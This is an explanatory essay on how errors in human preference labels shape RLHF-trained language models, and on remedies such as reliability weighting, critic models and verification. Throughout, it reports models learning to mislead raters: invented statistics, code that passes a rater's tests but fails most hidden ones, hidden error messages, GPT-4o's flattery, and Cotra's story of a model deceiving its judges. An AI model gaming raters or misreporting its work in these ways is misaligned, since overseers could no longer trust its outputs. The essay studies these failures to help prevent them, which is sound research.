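If raters are the cause, it is likely because they like supportive responses or share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes matter most when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, as in HH-RLHF and on Chatbot Arena. Shapira and colleagues therefore predict that using raters who didn't write the prompts would produce less agreeable models, though they haven't tested this. Adding raters may not help, because shared working conditions can bias them all in the same way (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026).

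Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop agreement from growing. It subtracts $\beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$ from the score of every response that endorses a false belief. In the first example this is 0.405, which equals the raters' bias. They haven't trained a model with this penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the score made a model less sycophantic. But to apply the penalty, the developer has to know which beliefs are false and detect when a response endorses one. Endorsement can be subtle, and a model in training may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

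*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two responses doesn't record whether the chosen one was better or only more agreeable. This is true of more labels of the same kind. But a rater who has looked up the answer can choose the correct response just as easily, so the choice itself isn't necessarily at fault.

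### An experiment with real raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. It used two tasks in which answers could be checked against an external standard. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, usually a story or an article, and argued for its choice. Several people with no time limit had already established the correct answer. In the second, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems, which came with an average of 34 tests each.

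The raters had experience with their task. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers to judge the answers to questions, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. These raters had three minutes per question and could see the whole passage. The researchers also hired ten students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

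The researchers trained the models with three different rewards. Two came from reward models for the questions, one trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other trained on Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63).

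| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved of their answers more often. With the first reward, raters did worse than chance. They don't seem to have made less effort after RLHF, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs.

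The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. One supported its choice with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Another wrote a program that passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The model's earlier program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test a rater tried. The newer program was also harder to read, so the rater had to rely on testing it.

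Wen and colleagues also trained the models with an accurate reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. They compared the results on 160 of the 250 questions for each task. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose much less than it had with the flawed reward. Since the training method was the same, this suggests that the flawed reward caused the damage.

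One objection is that three minutes was too short. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so raters had to search for the relevant part or trust the argument. Another objection is that such small models may have had little chance of earning more reward by giving correct answers. A more capable model might have improved its answers instead of its arguments. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the time limit or the raters' ability.

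### What happened when others repeated it

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found more serious problems in the code for the question task. The code didn't give either reward model the passage, so neither could check an answer against it. It gave the language model only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the language model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

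They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

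According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that missing information is part of a realistic setting, since real raters can't check everything. This has some merit, because a rater with three minutes to read 5,000 tokens can check an answer nearly as poorly as a reward model that never sees the passage. But a developer who wanted correct answers would not usually hide the passage from the model answering the questions.

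The replication covers only one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters, so they could not test whether a model that is right 72% of the time is still unusually convincing when it is wrong. They also found shortened text in about a third of the programming problems but did not rerun that task. The reward in the programming task could detect at least some wrong programs, so the missing text may explain less of the result there.

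I would therefore not take the error rates in the table as estimates for ordinary RLHF. The experiment is better evidence about a narrower case, in which the model can't find the right answer and the reward doesn't distinguish it from wrong ones, so training can only teach the model to sound right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and that it has done so in products trained on feedback from users. The best-known case of training on user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

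OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

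OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though their concern was more about tone and style. None of the checks before release tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

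The trial with users may have failed because it relied on much the same judgments as the new reward. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces flattery, and a test based on those ratings scores it as an improvement. The expert testers noticed something, probably because they applied a different standard.

OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the earlier version of the model. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

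The case is limited evidence about preference labels because a thumbs-up rates one response instead of comparing two, and it comes from a user, not a hired rater. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison with a model trained without the new reward. So we know that the update made the model more sycophantic, but not how much the ratings contributed.

### Why a truthful model can score lower

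GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice once millions of people used it. Some researchers expect a harder problem with more capable models, which could learn exactly when raters make mistakes.

When raters judge correctly, a model that always says what they will approve of gets the same reward as one that always reports the truth. It gets more reward when raters make a predictable mistake, so training that optimises hard enough for reward will favour it, even if raters are right 95% of the time. Random errors don't create this advantage because no model can predict them.

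In *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be catastrophic, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that the best prediction of raters' ratings includes their errors, because those errors follow patterns. A system that learned to predict the ratings perfectly and then maximised them would seek out the situations in which people are most wrong. He thinks a sufficiently powerful system would kill people in the process.

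Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, gives a longer version in a story about a model called Alex. A company trains Alex by rewarding good results on many difficult tasks, with people judging much of the work. Alex comes to understand how its training works and what its judges believe. Because the judges sometimes mistakenly reward deceit more highly than honesty, Alex learns to behave well in general and to deceive them when that pays off. The conclusion depends on Cotra's explicit, strong assumptions that the company builds the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to produce a very powerful model, and that the company takes only basic precautions against an AI takeover.

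*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu, described the underlying difficulty. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. If people ask whether the diamond is safe, the system could report what it knows, or it could predict what a person watching the video would say. In ordinary cases both give the same answer. If the training data includes even a few cases where the people were fooled, predicting what a person would say fits their labels better. If those cases were removed, both would fit equally well, and it isn't obvious which one the system would learn.

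The published dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argues that situations where ratings are far from what people want are dangerous because a powerful optimiser will search for them. By this argument, a reward model that was only slightly wrong everywhere would be fine. The dialogue is replying to a natural objection to Yudkowsky's conclusion: if a reward model is slightly wrong in a few places, we would expect to lose something in those places, not everything.

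The dialogue also describes how repeated feedback could produce deception that nobody intended. A model sometimes accidentally makes its work look better than it is. Raters discourage this when they notice it and reward it when they don't. Over many rounds, training leaves the misrepresentation that raters can't detect. But raters also reward work that is good, so the model learns some mixture of doing good work and making its work look good. The participants disagree about how much protection this offers, and the argument alone can't settle the question.

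### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can make some of these errors even when they reason well. Leon Lang and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You*, that seeing only part of what a model did can be enough to cause them.

Suppose two AI agents install software, and raters see only a log. Agent A succeeds 70% of the time and reports its failures. Agent B succeeds 60% of the time and hides every error message. Raters who take a clean log as proof of success will think that B always succeeds, so training favours B. In general, the average value that raters perceive is

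$$\text{perceived value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimate} - \text{underestimate}$$

For B this is $1.00 = 0.60 + 0.40 - 0$. If the agent that raters would score highest is truly worse than the best possible agent but looks at least as good, raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the agent spends effort showing raters that its work was good when they would have preferred it to spend that effort on the work itself.

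This result is a mathematical proof, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is. It holds even if the agent intends nothing, since an agent that hides error messages by chance would earn the same reward. Lang and colleagues show that a developer who knows exactly what raters see and believe can sometimes work out the right reward from their labels. In other cases, several rewards fit the labels equally well.

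### Limiting how far training goes

Systematic errors grow less if training stops early or the penalty $\beta$ is large, but so do good habits. In the first table, a 60% preference for wrong answers raises their share only from 2% to 3% when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0.2$, their share reaches 13%. If 73% of raters prefer a helpful habit that also starts at 2%, its share rises to only 5% at $\beta = 1$, compared with 75% at $\beta = 0.2$. A moderate penalty therefore helps when raters' sound preferences are stronger than their mistaken ones, but not when they prefer a falsehood as strongly as anything else.

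The best evidence for stopping early concerns a related problem, over-optimisation, in which a language model exploits the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries improved with more training against their reward model, but then became worse by the raters' own judgment. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this by using one reward model, the gold model, to label the training data for another. As they trained a language model against the second reward model, its score from that model kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell. The labels contained no mistakes by the gold model's standard, so the fall came from the second model's failure to learn that standard everywhere.

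Developers can detect over-optimisation by asking the raters again, because the raters can see that the responses have become worse. If the raters prefer the wrong responses, their approval keeps rising and the developer has no sign of when to stop training.

### Asking for new labels

Developers can also collect fresh labels on the trained model's current responses. This works well against errors that the reward model makes but raters don't. If a reward model wrongly gives high scores to a strange phrase, the trained model will use it often, raters will reject it, and the next reward model will learn to score it lower. Bai and colleagues updated their models with new labels about once a week and found that raters preferred the results.

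Fresh labels from the same raters can't correct a mistake those raters share. In the first example, training raises the share of wrong answers to 54%, so about half of all random pairs now contain one right and one wrong answer, up from 4%. The developer gets far more information about such pairs, but raters still chose the wrong answer in 60% of the new labels. The improvement Bai and colleagues reported isn't evidence against this, because raters judged it. To correct the mistake, the new labels would have to come from people who know more, have more time or can use some external check.

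### Learning more than the labels contain

A model may also learn what raters were trying to reward instead of copying their mistakes. Its earlier training may already enable it to distinguish true answers from false ones, and if most labels favour true answers, "give the true answer" is a simple rule that fits them fairly well. The replication by Chandna and colleagues offers some support for this. Its reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which have many known biases, yet it raised accuracy on unrelated reading questions by 23 percentage points once it was given the text.

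Burns and colleagues provide more systematic evidence, since their strong models usually outperformed their weak teachers. But the gains were small on preference labels, and with a much weaker teacher they often faded during training. This looks more like a temporary advantage than a reason to expect long training to produce honesty. One participant in the dialogue similarly says that a model may well form a good concept of what people want, but training on ratings could still lead it to aim for high ratings instead.

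Neither experiment comes close to the case that worries Cotra and Yudkowsky. The models probably couldn't predict their judges' mistakes well enough to plan around them, and in both experiments somebody could check whether an answer was good.

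## What can replace trusting every label?

A developer who doubts the labels can ask more people, give some people's answers more weight, or check the responses in another way. The right remedy depends on the error. Comparing raters' answers can expose slips, but exposing a mistake that most raters share requires outside information.

### More labels or more pairs?

The simplest remedy for random error is to have several people label each pair and use the majority choice. With three raters, this cuts an error rate of 17% to about 8%, but it uses three labels that could have gone to three different pairs. By the earlier rule, when a share $e$ of labels is wrong, the value of a label on a close pair is multiplied by $(1-2e)^2$. For close pairs, 3,000 labels are therefore worth about 1,300 error-free labels if they cover 3,000 pairs once each, and about 720 if they cover 1,000 pairs three times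 each.

For training, it is usually better to spend a labeling budget on more pairs than on repeated labels for the same pairs. Repeated labels make more sense in a test set, and they also show where raters disagree.

### Finding the reliable raters

A majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is without knowing the correct labels. It starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority's choice, and measures how often each rater matches that guess. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

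Suppose one rater prefers response A and two prefer B. On current estimates, the first rater is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time. If A is better, the chance of these three answers is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. If B is better, it is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. With no other reason to favour either response, the probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.144}{0.144 + 0.036} = 80\%$$

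The single rater outweighs the other two. In the next step, that rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer on this pair, and the other two get 0.2 each.

The information about reliability comes from the pattern of agreement. The first rater would agree with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while those two would agree with each other on only 52%. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the corresponding kappas are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and they give the first rater's accuracy:

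$$(2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)^2 = \frac{\kappa_{12}\,\kappa_{13}}{\kappa_{23}} = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

This gives an accuracy of 90%.

The same formula goes badly wrong when raters share a mistake. Suppose the first rater is a vet who is always right about dogs, while the other two always pick the confident reply. Those two agree with each other on every pair and with the vet on 60% of pairs. The formula then puts the vet's accuracy at 60% and the other two raters' at 100%. A rater with unusual but settled tastes would look unreliable for much the same reason.

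### Reliability estimates in language model training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid-Skene method to MultiPref, where 227 raters labelled 10,461 pairs. The raters could call a tie, so one accuracy figure per rater isn't enough. Instead, $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the chance that rater $j$ answers $k$ when the true answer is $t$, which allows for raters who call too many ties. The probability of each true answer is then

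$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

Here $y_j$ is rater $j$'s answer and $\pi_t$ is how common answer $t$ is overall.

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization drops every pair whose most likely answer is a tie. This removed 29% of the pairs in MultiPref, compared with 12% under a plain vote. It then gives more weight during DPO training to pairs on which reliable raters agree, though the weights range only from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for unanimity.

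The length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the gain came from the new labels, since using the weights without the reliability estimates raised the win rate to only 35.8%. Across two datasets, two language models and three training methods, 32 of 36 scores rose.

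The evidence from HelpSteer2 is weaker. That dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record as a stand-in for a person. Ordinary DPO on these labels lowered the Llama model's unadjusted win rate from 31.6% to 29.0%, and the new method recovered only 0.4 points. After adjustment for length, however, the model's win rate ended slightly higher than it started.

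Most datasets have one label per pair, which leaves no second rater for comparison. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, used the language model in training as the second opinion. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability $p$ of being better, and the rater's estimated reliability is $\eta$, the probability that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{\eta\, p}{\eta\, p + (1-\eta)(1-p)}$$

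With a 90% reliable rater and $p = 0.2$, the label still has a 69% chance of being correct. With $p = 0.05$, that falls to 32%, and training then pushes mostly towards the response the rater rejected. Training also updates the rater's reliability to the average $w$ of their labels.

On MultiPref, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. The largest reported gain, from 28.5% to 35.5%, is weaker evidence about human error because reward models had labelled that dataset and the method treated all the labels as one rater's. The size of that gain also depended on the starting reliability, as the win rate was 35.5% at 0.9 but about 31% at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55.

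Cao and colleagues warn that the method may fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, because it would then rely on the wrong labels. A milder version of this problem seems likely in ordinary use. If the language model already favours confident falsehoods, it will give a high $p$ to labels that also favour them and treat the one rater who checked the facts as careless.

### Testing and paying raters

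Developers can also try to prevent careless labels. The usual method is to have an expert relabel some of a rater's work, but Liu and colleagues show that this test has trouble distinguishing careful raters from careless ones. Suppose that on every pair, 73% of raters and 73% of experts prefer the same response. A rater who always pays attention will agree with the expert 60.6% of the time, while one who tosses a coin on a fifth of the pairs will agree 58.5% of the time. On three of the four datasets they examined, even an ideal expert who knew exactly how many people preferred each response would need to check 100 to 500 of a rater's labels to judge that rater reliably.

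Showing raters the same pair twice better separates attentive raters from careless ones. If an attentive rater repeats 90% of their choices, a rater who picks at random on a fifth of pairs repeats 82%, a gap of 8 points instead of 2. But the gap shrinks to about 5 points if attentive raters repeat only 74% of their choices, as in the three-day retest of clear preferences. Raters may also remember their first answer.

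Liu and colleagues then compare two ways to pay raters based on such tests. One contract pays a fixed bonus to raters who pass a threshold, and the other pays in proportion to measured consistency. Under either contract, the company does worse than if it could observe attention directly. As the number of test pairs $n$ grows, this loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ with the bonus and like $1/n$ with proportional pay. Going from 100 to 400 test pairs would therefore divide the loss by about 2.3 with the bonus and by 4 with proportional pay.

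This theorem applies to a rational, risk-averse rater whose only shortcut is to answer at random. Real raters have other shortcuts, such as always choosing the longer response, which is perfectly consistent and takes no reading. Pay based on repeated pairs could therefore replace random errors with systematic ones.

### Predicting a spread of preferences

Where people want different things, better raters won't remove the disagreement. Suppose 95% of raters prefer response A to response C, while half rank response B first and half rank it last. B then wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. No model that gives each response a single score can fit these win rates. If raters compare each pair equally often, fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives scores of about 0.66 for A, 0 for B and -0.66 for C. B's score makes it look mediocre, although every rater thinks it is either the best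 or the worst.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. B could then have the same average as before but a much wider spread. They also proved that when the data leaves out something that affects raters' choices, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by the average share of comparisons it would win, regardless of how much each person gains or loses.

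Averaging preferences does little harm when people disagree over a gold or silver necklace, but it matters more when one group finds a response useful and another finds it dangerous. HH-RLHF creates a split of this kind by mixing comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained distributional models, which predict a range of scores for each response, on both sets of labels together. They then scored each response using a value near the bottom of its range. Scored this way, the models favoured harmful replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training) less often than ordinary reward models did.

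Unless the data records each rater's choices, a wide spread could mean either that raters disagree about B or that they are guessing because B is too technical for them. Scoring by the bottom of the range may also train a model to avoid any response that a minority dislikes, however useful it is to everyone else.

### Checking instead of asking

For systematic errors, the most direct remedy is to use a test instead of a rater where possible. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference pairs that need no rater. In mathematics, a correct answer can be labeled as better than an incorrect one. For instructions such as "start each sentence with the letter g", a developer can prompt a model once with the instruction and once without it, then label the response produced with the instruction as better. A program should still check that this response followed the instruction,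 because the model may have failed to do so.

A test removes the rater's bias only for the thing it tests. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected responses to questions about images, many of them math problems or college-level questions in other subjects. Among the responses whose final answer matched the answer key, experts found flawed reasoning in 40%. Rewarding only the final answer would have encouraged that reasoning, much as rewarding programs for passing two easy tests encouraged faulty ones.

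Experts are expensive and can still disagree. Yasunaga and colleagues paid theirs 250 dollars an hour and assigned three to each item. In pilot rounds, all three gave the same verdict on whether a response was correct only 61% of the time. The researchers then gave them new written instructions to look for major errors and omissions and to ignore doubtful ones, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Unanimous agreement rose to 75%. If the experts' errors were independent, each expert's error rate fell from about 15% to 9%.

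Some of that improvement may come from raters agreeing on what to ignore, which doesn't make them better at spotting false claims. Rubrics, which replace the single question of which response is better with a list of specific criteria, have the same limit. A criterion that every citation must exist can stop a confident tone from distracting a rater. But the rater still has to look up the citations, and the rubric's author has to think of including that criterion.

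Having people rate responses to prompts they didn't write might reduce sycophancy. This costs less but is awkward in practice because, as Lambert points out, a long conversation can't easily continue if the person typing has to wait for someone else to choose a response.

### Raters with a critic

When no test exists, a model can point raters to possible mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. To create training examples, contractors inserted bugs into programs and described each bug as if they had just found it. The researchers compared critiques from people alone, from the model alone, and from people who could edit the model's draft.

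On naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of unaided people 63% of the time. They preferred the critiques of people working with the model to those of unaided people more than 60% of the time. The model alone also caught more bugs than the paid reviewers. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, but reported fewer that didn't exist.

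CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. This is good evidence that raters miss errors they can recognise once someone points them out. The evidence about preference labels is less direct, because the main experiments measured the quality of critiques, not whether raters then chose the better of two responses. People also judged many of the critiques, and they could have mistaken a persuasive false alarm for a real error.

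Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested what kind of help raters should get by having people check factual claims with an AI assistant. The assistant made people more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This fits the concern about shared errors, since a rater who copies the assistant's verdict no longer provides a second opinion.

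### Which pairs should people label?

Human labels cost far more than model labels, so developers want to use them where they help most. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, collected both kinds of label for every pair in MultiPref. They trained reward models on various mixtures of the two, then fitted another model to predict which mixture would do best on RewardBench. The mixtures it selected did 7 to 13% better than human or model labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

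This approach uses results to identify where people are more useful, rather than assuming it. But it depends on the standard used to measure those results. If RewardBench's answer key is biased towards a certain style, the approach will send pairs to whichever labeller prefers that style.

Xu and colleagues make a stronger assumption in RLTHF, where people correct some of GPT-4o's labels. The researchers train a reward model on those labels, then sort the pairs by how strongly the model agrees with each label. They keep the labels with strong agreement, reverse those with strong disagreement without human review, and have people label the pairs where the disagreement is milder. They then train a new reward model on the improved set and repeat the process.

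On TL;DR, this raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the data. Per human label, the gain was 5.3 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs, and on HH-RLHF it was 15.9 times as large. (The answer key in both cases was the altered set of human labels described earlier.)

The choice of pairs can't explain these gains by itself. The method also counts each human label four times and leaves doubtful model labels out of training. Five rounds of human labels raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7% with those two steps, but only to 75.8% without them.

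RLTHF also assumes that the model is right on the pairs it finds easy and that people are right on the pairs it finds hard. People check the easy pairs by looking at a sample of less than 0.1% of the data. That would reveal a general misunderstanding of the task, but probably not a confident mistake on one rare topic. The assumption about hard pairs is more doubtful. People may well judge better than the model when the choice depends on a company's own rules or on what a customer wants. When it depends on an obscure fact, the rater may know no more than the model, and RLTHF will be sending people the pairs they are most likely to get wrong.

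### What a dataset would have to record

Developers need to know which errors their labels contain before they can choose between these remedies. They can't learn that from a dataset that records only which response was preferred in each comparison.

| What to record | What it would help measure |
|---|---|
| Some pairs labelled twice by the same rater | Slips and unsettled preferences |
| A code for each rater, and several raters on some pairs | Whether the same people keep making the same unusual choice |
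| Ties and the strength of each preference | How many choices the form forced on people |
| The rater's reason for the choice | Whether a longer response won for its length or its content |
| A random sample checked by tests, sources or experts | Errors that most raters share |

These additions don't need to be large. If 17% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 500 verified pairs would put the error rate between about 14% and 20%. The sample must be random to estimate how common errors are. To measure a particular bias, researchers would also need enough verified pairs of the right kind, such as those where the more confident response is false. Raters' reasons are the least dependable item on the list, because raters don't always know what swayed them.

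Little of this is available to outsiders. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent human datasets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Public data is scarce partly because even a small contract with a data company can cost about $500,000, and its standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the results. Huang and colleagues found very few public datasets with several labels per pair. They tested their method on two, and only one of these, MultiPref, identified its raters.
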